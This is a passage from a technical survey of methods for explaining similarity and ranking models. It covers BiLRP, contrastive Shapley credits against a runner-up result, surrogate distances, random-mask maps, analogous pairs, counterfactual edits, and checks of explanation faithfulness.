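where $h$ is the number of embedding dimensions. So BiLRP can run ordinary LRP once per dimension on each input and multiply the results at the end, which takes $2h$ passes. For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, the last feature layer of VGG-16 contains 8,192 numbers. Eberle and colleagues reduced these to 100 with a random projection, which cut the work to 200 passes but also slightly changed the score they were explaining.

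They prove that for networks of the usual kind with all biases set to zero, the credits add up exactly to the score. With biases, some of the score belongs to no part of either input. The standard VGG-16 has biases, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their examples.

### A test with a known answer

To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. They trained a small network to reproduce the program's output. The correct explanation of each score is the list of matching digits.

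Hessian × Product found most of the matches but also gave negative credit to some pairs that had no effect. BiLRP with $\gamma = 0.09$ removed much of this negative credit and came closest to the correct explanation. The best value of $\gamma$ was small and nonzero.

This test gives BiLRP one advantage, because BiLRP shrinks negative credits and a count of matches contains none. Real similarity models penalize mismatches, as the CLIP results suggest, and for them a high $\gamma$ could hide negative credits that belong in the explanation. The test also assumes that two models with the same outputs must have the same explanation. The network matches the program on sequences of digits, but both methods also depend on the network's behaviour between those sequences, where the program has no output to compare with. $\gamma$ can't be chosen this way when the correct explanation isn't known. For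 VGG-16, the researchers set it to between 0 and 0.5, depending on the layer.

### What BiLRP showed about VGG-16

VGG-16 dates from 2014, so the following results are mainly of historical interest. Eberle and colleagues used the dot product of its last features as a similarity score. BiLRP matched the eyes in two pictures of birds, the front parts of two planes, and a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. The small calf example described earlier comes from the same set. These features keep a coarse grid of positions, and the dot product compares each position only with the same position in the other picture. The large animals in the calf example may therefore have failed to match partly because they were in different places.

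For faces, the last layer (31) matched only a few features, such as the eyes or nose, while a middle layer (17) matched much more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer was too specialized to transfer to other tasks. They checked this by training simple classifiers on the features from each layer:

| Dataset | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
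| Unconstrained Facial Images | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Illustrations from old astronomy books | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was the most accurate on all three datasets, so the explanations were a useful guide. But specialization may not be the only reason. At the image size used for the faces, layer 31 has an eighth as many features as layer 17 and records positions much more coarsely.

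BiLRP also revealed a flaw in a measure of invariance that compares the similarity of neighbouring video frames with that of frames in general. By this measure, the last layer was best at recognizing the same scene despite movement. But in a clip of a football player taking a corner kick, much of the similarity came from the corner flag, which didn't move.

In a project on historical astronomical tables, the group built its own network to detect pairs of digits. On one pair of tables with the same content, BiLRP showed that this network matched the numbers, while VGG-16 relied partly on the tables' borders. Opitz and colleagues report that Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to text encoders in 2024.

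### Comparing two results

None of these experiments used a competing result as the reference. BiLRP cannot use one, because its rule determines the reference. The integrated Jacobians formula allows one, since it holds for any $r_y$. If we set $r_y$ to the foil $b$ and $r_x$ to zero, the credits in the guitar example are 0 for the guitars and 1 for the people. But with real inputs, this choice brings back the earlier problems of blending two pictures and aligning their parts.

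The alternative is to compute one matrix for $(x,y)$ and one for $(x,b)$, both with the usual reference, and subtract. We can't do this cell by cell, because the columns of the first matrix are parts of $y$ and those of the second are parts of $b$. If the foil has its guitar in the second region, cell-by-cell subtraction gives the guitar in $x$ credits of +4 and −4, as in the misaligned table of the previous section. But both matrices have the same rows, which are the parts of $x$. So we first add up each row and then subtract:

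| | Row sum with $y$ | Row sum with $b$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar region of $x$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Person region of $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The result is the same wherever the guitar is in the foil.

For integrated Jacobians, the difference between the row sums has a simple form if $y$ and $b$ share the same reference:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(x,y) - \sum_j A_{ij}(x,b) = (x_i - r_{x,i})\sum_k J^x_{ki}\,(e_{y,k} - e_{b,k}).$$

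This is ordinary integrated gradients for the lead, with $y$ and $b$ held fixed, so finding which parts of the query favoured $y$ doesn't require any pairs. It takes one gradient per point on the path, which is 50 in the example above instead of 76,800. The full matrix for $(x,y)$ is needed only to find what those parts matched in $y$. In the guitar example, the person's row shows that the match was with the person in $y$.

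Subtraction also makes the approximate version more accurate. The credits add up to

$$s(x,y) - s(x,b) - \bigl[s(r_x,y) - s(r_x,b)\bigr],$$

so the only error, apart from the numerical one, is the extent to which the blank query itself prefers $y$ to $b$. With the bias of (1, 0), the credits for $x$ and $y$ missed half of the score of 10. The foil now scores 9, and the blank query scores 3 with both results, so the difference between the two maps adds up to exactly 1, the correct lead. With text, the padding may have a different length for $y$ and $b$. The references then differ, and part of this advantage is lost.

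Adding up the rows hides which part of the foil scored badly. If $b$ scored lower because of something extra in it, such as the dog in the earlier example, the user has to look at the columns of $b$'s own matrix.

Moeller and colleagues' experiment with altered captions is the closest thing to a published test of such comparisons. They took a photograph $x$ with a correct caption $y$ and created an altered caption $b$ by replacing one object in $y$ with another plausible one. They then compared the credit between the object's box in the photograph and the original word with the credit between the same box and the new word. Subtracting one credit from the other makes sense because the box is the same both times and the new word takes the place of the old one.

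On a small set of hand-altered COCO captions, the similarity and the credit between the box and the word both fell in 95% of cases. On a second set, with captions generated from a template, the similarity fell in 89% of cases but the credit in only 74%. So in at least 15% of the cases in the second set, the similarity fell but the credit did not. The encoder mixes information between words, so the new word may have changed how the rest of the caption matched the photograph. Comparing the full row sums would include those changes, but the experiment covered only the one word.

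## Surrogate distances, random masks, analogous pairs and edits

Some other methods also need only the model's scores but, unlike the game-based ones, don't treat the parts of an input as players. They approximate the model near one pair, average random masks, find other pairs with the same relation, or search for a change that reverses a ranking. Their results rarely add up to a lead, and some contain no credits.

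### A surrogate distance

LIME, like Kernel SHAP, fits a linear formula to the model's scores for altered inputs. As Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, point out, a linear formula can't express how far apart two inputs are on a feature, because that requires terms such as $(x_j-y_j)^2$. They fit a distance instead:

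$$\delta(x,y) \approx (x-y)^\top A\,(x-y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's distance, for example one minus the cosine, and the matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each feature. To find $A$, they alter both inputs at random, compute the model's distance for each altered pair and minimize the squared error, giving more weight to pairs close to the original. They also require $A$ to be positive semidefinite, so the formula never gives a negative distance. Features $j$ and $k$ then contribute

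$$C_{jk} = (x_j-y_j)\,A_{jk}\,(x_k-y_k).$$

One of their examples compares "A man is playing a harp" with "A man is playing a keyboard", which have a distance of 0.38. Each feature records whether a sentence contains a particular word. Only two features differ, by 1 for "harp" and −1 for "keyboard". With made-up values for $A$, the calculation could be

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.30 & 0.11\\ 0.11 & 0.30\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = 0.30+0.30-0.11-0.11 = 0.38.$$

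Each instrument adds 0.30 because only one sentence mentions it. The negative terms reduce the total because replacing one instrument with another changes the meaning less than two unrelated changes would.

Words that appear in both sentences contribute nothing, because $x_j-y_j$ is zero for them. The method therefore explains only why the sentences aren't closer, not why they are as close as they are. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest converting distance into similarity by giving every pair of features an equal share of 1 and subtracting that pair's $C_{jk}$. With six different words, each shared word then gets 0.17 in total and each instrument gets −0.02. These values add up to the similarity of 0.62, but "a" gets as much as "playing", regardless of how the model uses the two words. The diagonal of $A$ is more informative, because its entry for "playing" estimates how much distance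 the word would add if only one sentence contained it.

This weakness matters less in a comparison. If we fit one surrogate to $(x,y)$ and another to $(x,b)$, a feature that all three inputs share cancels out, while one that only $b$ lacks counts against $b$. In the guitar example, with squared distance between embeddings, $y$ is at distance 0 from the query and $b$ is at distance 1, entirely because of the person. With a real model, the two fits can differ on a feature even when $y$ and $b$ are equal on it, and nobody has tested how often this happens.

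Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested how well the surrogates generalize by using the explanation of one pair to predict the distance of a neighbouring pair. The table gives the average error. JSLIME is an early version of Hamilton and colleagues' regression for pairs of parts, which puts no constraint on $A$.

| Data | Full $A$ | Diagonal $A$ | LIME | JSLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.462 | 0.321 |
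| Patients | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.192 | 0.150 |
| Iris flowers | 0.676 | 0.922 | 1.093 | 1.208 |

JSLIME fitted the explained pairs best on all three datasets, so the constraint reduces accuracy somewhat there but helps with neighbouring pairs. The errors are still large for distances that lie between 0 and 1. For the irises, always guessing 0.5 would have done better than any of the four methods. The sentence results may also suffer because each explanation used only 10 altered pairs, while $A$ has 21 different entries even with six words.

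### Random masks

Distance Explainer makes a heat map of one input relative to a reference example, such as a picture of a bee relative to a picture of a fly. It makes masked copies of the bee picture, 1,000 by default, each with random areas hidden, and ranks them by their cosine distance to the fly picture. It keeps the nearest 10% and the farthest 10%, adds up the masks of the near group and subtracts those of the far group. A pixel gets a positive value if it was visible more often in the near group than in the far group. Unlike in RELAX, an area with no effect on the distance should average zero, because it is equally likely to be visible in both groups.

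*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* reports that weighting the masks by distance, as older methods do, worked badly because the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001. Ranking the masks solves this but discards the size of the differences, so a map for a negligible effect can look as strong as one for a large one.

Ranking can also lose the relative sizes of the credits, as the guitar example shows. Masking the query's two regions gives four versions, whose dot products with $y$ are 5 (both regions visible), 4 (guitar only), 1 (person only) and 0 (neither). The Shapley credits are 4 for the guitar and 1 for the person. If we rank the versions and keep the top and bottom quarter, the guitar and the person get equal credit. If we keep the top and bottom half, the guitar gets all the credit and the person gets none. To explain the lead of $y$ over $b$, we could rank the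 masks by that lead instead of by distance to one example. If we then keep the top and bottom half, only the person gets a positive value.

In the paper's own tests, the number of masks mattered more than the choice of masks. Maps for the bee and the fly looked much the same whether the method kept 10% or 50% of the masks at each end of the ranking, and masks from the middle contained hardly any signal. Between runs with different random masks, the standard deviation per pixel was 0.139 with 100 masks, 0.064 with 500 and 0.031 with 2,000, so halving the noise takes about four times as many masks. Some maps stabilized only at around 5,000.

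The explanation can change with how much of the picture is left visible. For a picture of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when at most 10% of the picture was visible, but the body of the car when 30% or more was. A wheel could belong to a bicycle if the car around it is hidden, but not if the car is visible. Both maps may be correct, but a user who sees only one won't know about the other.

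The experiments used a small set of pictures with CLIP and with two ImageNet classifiers, whose 1,000 class probabilities served as the embedding. For two pictures of bees, deleting the 15% of pixels that most supported the similarity raised the distance almost to its maximum. Deleting pixels at random had little effect until more than half were gone. Adding noise to the picture barely changed the maps, with sensitivity scores of 0.06 and 0.04 for two pairs. However, this test reused the same masks, so it didn't measure the variation between runs.

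Another test shuffled the network's weights, which should destroy a map that depends on what the model has learned. Shuffling the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, destroyed the map almost immediately. But when the researchers shuffled only one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, the new map had a correlation of up to 0.92 with the original. They couldn't explain this result.

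### Analogous pairs

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also propose explaining a pair by showing other pairs with the same relation. For a guitar and a guitar player, an analogous pair might be a piano and a pianist. The relation holds for a different instrument, which suggests that the added person matters and the kind of instrument doesn't.

To find $k$ analogies $(z_i, z_i')$ for the pair $(x,y)$, they minimize

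$$\sum_i \bigl(\delta(z_i,z_i')-\delta(x,y)\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i G_i - \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} \delta_{\min}^2(i,j).$$

The first term favours pairs that are as far apart as $x$ and $y$. In the second, $G_i$ is one minus the cosine between the directions $\phi(z_i')-\phi(z_i)$ and $\phi(y)-\phi(x)$, where the embedding $\phi$ can come from a different model. The last term rewards variety. To compute $\delta_{\min}(i,j)$, the method matches the two members of one analogy with those of the other in the way that gives the smaller total distance. Like the surrogate, this method works with differences, so if $x$ and $y$ have the same embedding, there is no direction to match.

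In one example, two sentences at a distance of 0.19 describe foreign logging and fishing, but only one mentions a "dolphin scheme". The analogous pair, at a distance of 0.21, is about Singapore's trade with the United States, and only one sentence adds that Singapore is a small city-state. Together, the pairs suggest that extra context adds only a little distance. The analogies aren't always this good. One analogy for the harp and keyboard pair was "Women are running" and "Two women are running", which has a distance of 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the original pair.

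The search is greedy: at each step, it adds the pair that lowers the objective most. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues justify the search's efficiency by proving that the objective is submodular, which means that a new pair adds less to the objective the more pairs the set already contains. This holds because the first two terms for a new pair don't depend on the rest of the set, while its reward for variety grows with the set.

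Submodularity alone doesn't make greedy search reliable here. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues cite Svitkina and Fleischer (2008) for a guarantee, but that paper, *Submodular Approximation*, shows that minimizing a submodular function under a size limit is hard even to approximate in general. The best guaranteed factor is of order $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ for $n$ candidates, and it comes from a different algorithm, for which Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues found no software. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) shows that greedy search reaches at least half the best value when maximizing quality plus variety. Abbasi Zadeh and Ghadiri (2015), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Semi-metric Spaces*, extend this to distances that satisfy only a weaker triangle inequality. Both results require a quality score that never falls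 as the set grows, but here every analogy adds a penalty.

A better reason to trust greedy search is that the experiments gave variety very little weight, with $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. Without the variety term, the objective would be a sum of separate values, one for each pair, and greedy search would find the exact minimum by picking the pairs with the lowest values. With three analogies and distances of at most 1, the variety term can't exceed 0.24, so the greedy result is at most 0.24 above the minimum. By comparison, the direction terms alone can reach 3.

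In a user study, 41 people saw explanations for ten pairs of sentences and guessed whether the model rated each pair as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Most had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. Analogies and the full surrogate led to significantly more correct guesses than the diagonal surrogate, analogies chosen by direction alone, or examples chosen by an older method. The top two did not differ significantly. However, participants also saw the model's distances for the analogies, or the surrogate's estimate for the pair itself, and could often have used these numbers to pick the right category without understanding the reason for the model's rating. Ten pairs is also a small sample to generalize from.

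### Edits that change a ranking

An edit explains a ranking by showing what would change it. The edit can lower a document's rank, raise it, or reword the query so that two documents swap places.

*CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) looks for the fewest sentences whose removal pushes a document out of the top results. In one example, a fake news article ranks third for "covid outbreak". Removing its first and last sentences, which each contain both search words, drops it to eleventh. The method tries removing single sentences first, then pairs and so on, re-ranking the document each time, so no smaller set would have been enough.

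Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, look for words that would help a document that missed the top results. For each query, they train a simple classifier to predict from word counts whether a document makes the top results. They then search for a few changes to the counts that would change the classifier's prediction, and keep only solutions that add words. They add these words to the document and check its rank in the real retrieval system.

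On short web passages, the added words improved the rank in 75% of cases for ColBERT, which keeps several vectors per text, and in 82% for MonoT5, which reads the query and the document together. Adding the missing query words instead improved it in 56% and 52% of cases, respectively. Any improvement in rank counted as a success, even if the document stayed outside the top results. The edits were also too large to isolate a single reason, averaging 13 or 14 words for passages of about 65 words.

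The third kind of edit is closest to the question "why $y$ rather than $b$?". *CFE2* (Xu, Lamba and colleagues, 2023) replaces as few words of the query as possible until the lower-ranked document overtakes the higher one. A language model suggests the new words, given the lower-ranked document as input. This worked in at least 99.8% of cases on five datasets. Using a summary of the lower-ranked document as the query worked in 97% to 99%, so the main advantage of *CFE2* is that its queries stay closer to the original.

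### Edits compared with credits

Chandna and Sen compared their added words with those highlighted by two kinds of attribution. The overlap was 21% with attributions for single documents and 10% with attributions for whole result lists. An attribution for a document mainly highlights words the document contains, while the edit adds words it lacks, so the small overlap isn't evidence that either method is wrong.

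Edits and credits can involve different features, even for the same lead. In the guitar example, $y$ leads $b$ by 1, and the person gets all the credit. To make $b$ overtake $y$, we could add a person of strength above 2 to $b$'s empty region, or raise the strength of $b$'s guitar from 4 to just over 5. The guitar needs the smaller change because the query gives guitars twice as much weight as people. To make $y$ fall behind $b$ by deleting one region, we have to delete the guitar, since deleting the person only produces a tie. Both the smaller change and the deletion involve the guitar, although it contributes nothing to the lead.

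Editing the query avoids this because it changes both scores. Under cosine similarity, removing the person from the query gives $b$ a score of 1 and $y$ a score of 0.89, so $b$ moves ahead of $y$. This edit identifies the person, as the credits do.

The choice of method therefore depends on what the user wants to know:

| Method | Question | Prefer it to credit division when |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate distance | Which differences keep these two inputs apart? | The features have clear names, as in patient records |
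| Distance Explainer | Which regions bring this picture closer to that example? | A rough map is enough and gradients aren't available |
| Analogous pairs | Which other pairs are related in the same way? | The reason is a relation that no single word or region captures |
| Edit to a document | What would make this document rise or fall? | The user can change the document |
| Edit to the query | What search would put the other result first? | The user wants to search again |

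Credit division is better when the user wants to know how much each part contributed to an existing lead. An author who wants a page to rank higher needs an edit, even if the edit adds something that did not contribute to the original gap.

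## Checking an explanation

A convincing heat map can still misrepresent the model. Four checks can reveal such errors, though each misses some. The first two take little computation, so we can run them by hand on the guitar example.

### Adding up the credits

The credits should add up to the difference they are meant to explain. The lead of $y$ over $b$ is 5 − 4 = 1, so credits of 0 for the guitar and 1 for the person pass. Credits of 4 for the guitar and 1 for the person add up to 5, so they instead explain why $y$ scored better than a blank picture.

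The error we can accept depends on the size of the lead. An error of 0.02 is small next to a similarity of 0.8, but it is two thirds of a lead of 0.03.

Some methods always pass this check. Kernel SHAP, for example, forces its credits to have the right total, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual credits are right. With integrated gradients, a wrong total usually means the path has too few points. Weighted Banzhaf credits needn't add up to the lead, so the user has to compare predicted leads with actual ones instead.

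### Replacing parts with the foil's parts

For the second check, we replace the parts of $y$ with the corresponding parts of $b$ one at a time, from most credit to least, and record the lead after each replacement. We then do the same in many random orders. The lead always ends at zero, because $y$ has turned into $b$, but the explanation fails if the lead doesn't shrink faster in order of credit than in the random orders.

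With only two regions, one replacement is enough to see the difference:

| What filled the gaps | Credits (guitar, person) | Sum | Lead after replacing the top region | Average lead after replacing a random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blank | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $b$ with its guitar in the second region | 4, −3 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 |

The first and third explanations pass both checks, and the second fails both. But the third is the misleading one from the alignment problem. The only warning sign is that replacing one region takes the lead from 1 past zero to −3, so that region accounted for much more than the lead.

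*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a stricter measure called infidelity, which tests the size of the credits as well as their order. Adapted to a foil, it replaces a random set $R$ of parts and compares the predicted loss of score with the actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl(s(x,y) - s(x,y_{R \to b})\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $y_{R \to b}$ is $y$ with the parts in $R$ taken from $b$. The misaligned credits get a perfect infidelity of zero. Replacing the guitar region lowers the score by 4 and replacing the person region raises it by 3, exactly as predicted. The credits describe the mixtures correctly, but the user wasn't asking about a picture with two guitars. Tests of this kind compare credits with the value function, so they can't show that we chose the wrong value function.

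In real pictures, the top parts often form one connected region, while randomly chosen parts are scattered and may damage the picture more. The random control is fairer if it uses random regions of the same size and shape as the top region.

### Changing the reference slightly

The third check can catch the alignment problem. We repeat the explanation with a slightly different reference and check whether the parts keep the same ranking. Common measures of agreement are the share of the top $k$ parts that stay in the top $k$, and rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's. In the example, moving the foil's guitar to the other region moves the guitar from last to first in the ranking. For photographs, we could shift or crop the foil a little. If the encoder turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 feature map, a shift of 32 pixels moves everything by one cell.

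The new reference must keep the question the same. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about tests that change the input. Such tests usually add a little noise to a picture and check whether the map stays the same, but the noise may also change the model's prediction. In one example, the model misclassified about half of the copies with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. A map that changes along with the prediction may be correct, so Kiourti and colleagues compare only inputs that are close to the original and get nearly the same score from the model.

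We can apply the same rule to references by using only foils that resemble $b$ and score about as well with the query. The picture $c$ from an earlier section, which has a more prominent player, fails this rule because it scores 6, so its different credits are answers to a different question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise counts dependence on the reference as a failure only if researchers leave their reference unstated or present the result as the one true attribution.

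A method that samples random masks first needs two runs with the same foil and different masks, to show how much the ranking changes by chance alone.

### Randomizing the weights

The last check, also used for Distance Explainer, is to replace the model's weights with random ones, which should change the map a lot. When Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for classifiers, two older gradient methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed it. A method can pass and still be of little use, because a map of pure noise would also pass.

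A foil complicates this check because the credit is zero wherever $y$ and $b$ are identical, whatever the weights. The two pictures in the guitar example differ only in the person region, so even a random encoder would assign the whole lead to that region, although the lead might be negative. A correct map would therefore seem to fail the check. The comparison should cover only the parts where the two pictures differ, and if there is only one such part, the check is uninformative.

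Another version of this check retrains the model on shuffled labels. For an encoder trained on matching pairs, one could shuffle the pairs instead, but that requires retraining the encoder.

### How the methods compared in 2022

Hamilton and colleagues ran a version of the replacement test on several methods, using blur instead of a foil. They paired each picture from Pascal VOC, a collection with outlined objects, with a similar picture containing an object of the same class. They made a heat map for one picture in each pair, blurred the 30% of its pixels with the most credit, and measured how far the cosine similarity fell. A larger drop counts as a better result. They used four networks, all trained on labelled pictures except MoCo v2, which was trained without labels.

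The table gives the average drop for five of the methods. The last column gives the average efficiency error (how far the credits were from the total they should reach) as a range over the four networks.

| Method | DenseNet121 | MoCo v2 | ResNet50 | VGG11 | Efficiency error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.27 |
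| IG SAM | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.02–0.05 |
| SAM | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.47–0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.46–14.9 |

Grad-CAM's largest error, 14.9, was on ResNet50. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so these maps weren't on the same scale as the score. The mismatch in scale doesn't affect the blurring test, which uses only the ranking of the pixels.

The ranking of the methods depended somewhat on the data. On photographs from COCO, IG SAM scored 0.24 with MoCo v2, hardly more than Grad-CAM's 0.23. On pictures of products for sale, Kernel SHAP scored 0.18 with MoCo v2, below Grad-CAM's 0.20. That result looks like an outlier, because Kernel SHAP was well ahead with the other three networks. Hamilton and colleagues compared the methods only with one another, so we don't know how much blurring a random 30% of the pixels would have reduced the similarity.

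Credits for pairs need a different test. Hamilton and colleagues selected an object in one picture and used the pair credits to find the matching area in the other. They then hid everything except those two areas and measured the remaining similarity. A higher score is better, because the model should still give matching areas a high similarity. With MoCo v2, Kernel SHAP and LIME scored 0.74, SAM 0.72 and IG SAM 0.70, while a simple method that covers squares of both pictures scored 0.69. The best and worst methods were at most 0.06 apart on every network, so the test hardly separates them. Part of the remaining similarity may come from the filler, which is much the same in both pictures.

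They also measured how well this area overlapped with the annotators' outline. With MoCo v2, the overlap was about 0.70 for the four main methods and 0.57 for the covering method. As Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge, overlap doesn't directly measure how good an explanation is, since a model may rely on an object's surroundings.

The paper and its supplement don't test explanations relative to a competing result, and the evaluations of FIxLIP and COCOA don't either. Williford and colleagues' face benchmark and Moeller and colleagues' altered captions come closer, but neither replaces parts of the top search result with parts of the runner-up. There appears to be no published figure for how often a map relative to the runner-up identifies the parts that made the top result score higher.

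### Why deletion tests can mislead

A method has an advantage if it fills in the removed parts of an input the same way the test does. In Hamilton and colleagues' benchmark, Kernel SHAP learned its credits from pictures with the same 25-pixel blur that the test used. LIME used the same kind of superpixels but filled them with an average colour, so its slightly lower scores may partly reflect that mismatch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a general result by Yeh and colleagues that explains the advantage. For any given way of altering inputs, fitting a regression to inputs altered that way gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity.

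When the question is about a particular foil, we can't avoid this problem by using different filler in the test. But we can test the credits on mixtures that the method didn't use for fitting. A second test with other filler shows how far the explanation holds beyond the chosen comparison. The digit-matching test for BiLRP avoids the problem because we know the correct explanation in advance.

Unrealistic masked inputs can distort the test as well as the credits, because the score may fall due to the unrealistic input rather than the loss of important features. Hooker and colleagues addressed this for classifiers with a test called ROAR. It removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls more than after removing random features. Inputs with such gaps are no longer unfamiliar to the new model because it was trained on them.

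ROAR is a poor fit for search, however. Retraining a large encoder for every point on a curve is impractical, and the new model may learn to use evidence that the original did not use. ROAR is therefore better at showing which features carry information than at explaining why a particular model ranked $y$ above $b$.

A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic inputs. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP create, so the explanations looked harmless. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should also compare the model's scores on real pairs that differ mainly in the feature they suspect.

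Different tests often favor different methods, so one good result isn't enough. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that a method that ranks highest on one measure of faithfulness often ranks lowest on another.

### The cost in model calls

Checking an explanation can take more computation than making it. The table uses Hamilton and colleagues' settings of 5,000 model calls per map for Kernel SHAP and 100 for IG SAM. They used 20,000 to 40,000 calls to compute credits for pairs.

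| Check | Kernel SHAP | IG SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the credits | 2 | 2 |
| Replacement in ten steps, with 100 random orders | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Ten slightly different foils | 50,000 | about 1,000 |
| Random weights in five stages | 25,000 | about 500 |

The first two checks take little enough compute to run on every explanation. The last one tests how the method works with a particular encoder, so a sample of queries for each encoder should be enough. Repeating the map with other foils is worth the extra compute when someone will act on a single explanation.

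### Credit for irrelevant features

Some researchers think that checking cannot fix the usual Shapley scores, because they are computed from the wrong game. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that even exact scores can be nonzero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for features that are relevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, collect later evidence and conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP.

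One of their examples has two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), whose output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this output, and changing feature 2 alone has no effect. Yet if we fill in missing features by averaging over all four possible inputs, feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25.

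They blame the value function and propose another:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In this game, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. For numerical outputs, the user has to decide how large a change still counts as the same prediction.

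Proving such a guarantee is hard for a large neural network, so their tool, nuSHAP, can check it on a sample of inputs instead. They compared its top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for irises. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the irises. A low overlap also doesn't show which tool is right, because the two tools divide different quantities.

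Most of the objections to this criticism appear in the critics' own papers, which raise them in order to answer them:

- Relevance and Shapley credit may simply be different measures. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a score is still misleading if a feature with no bearing on the prediction can get the most credit.
- The examples might be rare, and they treat class labels as numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) raises both points, and Létoffé and colleagues answer with examples that have continuous outputs.
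- The fault may lie in one choice of game. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions that differ in how they fill gaps. Létoffé and colleagues largely agree, since they keep the Shapley formula and change only the game.

Marques-Silva made the case again in a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining answers to database queries, suggests instead that other measures derived from the Shapley value could avoid the drawbacks.

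For comparisons, the important question is whether the problem remains when there is only one reference. We can find out by running the example separately for each possible reference:

| Reference | Its output | Credit for feature 1 | Credit for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

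Feature 1 gets zero only because +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, as in the earlier examples that averaged over many references. Using a single foil prevents this cancellation, which is one part of the problem.

Relative to (0, 0), feature 2 gets twice as much credit as feature 1, although replacing it alone leaves the output at 1. Its credit comes from the mixture (0, 1), whose output of 1.5 is higher than that of either the input or the reference. Replacing either feature alone doesn't reduce the lead of 1.5, which is a warning sign in the replacement check. This happens because the two features overlap, which a single number for each feature hides. The overlap appears in the Harsanyi dividends, which are 1.5 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 and −2 for the pair.

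Changing the game doesn't solve the alignment problem either. Suppose we adapt the proposed game to one foil and let $v(S)$ be 1 if $y$ still beats $b$ when $b$ fills the gaps. With the original foil, the person gets 1 and the guitar gets 0. If the foil's guitar is in the second region instead, the values swap. This game suits a user who wants to know which parts are enough to keep $y$ in first place, but it can't show how much each part contributed to the lead. The usual game is better for that.

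### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, in its July 2026 version, proposes ten things that any study using attributions should report. They fit comparisons well, and for the guitar example they take only a few lines:

| What to report | Guitar example |
|---|---|
| Model and the number explained | Average of two regions, dot product; $s(x,y) - s(x,b) = 5 - 4 = 1$ |
| Parts and display | Two regions of $y$; signed credits, nothing cut off or rescaled |
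| Reference | The runner-up $b$ |
| Value function | Missing regions of $y$ come from the same position in $b$ |
| Path or sampling | All four subsets of the two regions |
| Axioms | All four Shapley axioms |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Randomization check | Uninformative, because $y$ and $b$ differ in only one region |
| Faithfulness and stability | Replacing the person region reduces the lead from 1 to 0, against 0.5 for a random region; moving the foil's guitar reverses the ranking |
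| Known failure modes | The credits depend on how the regions of $y$ and $b$ line up |

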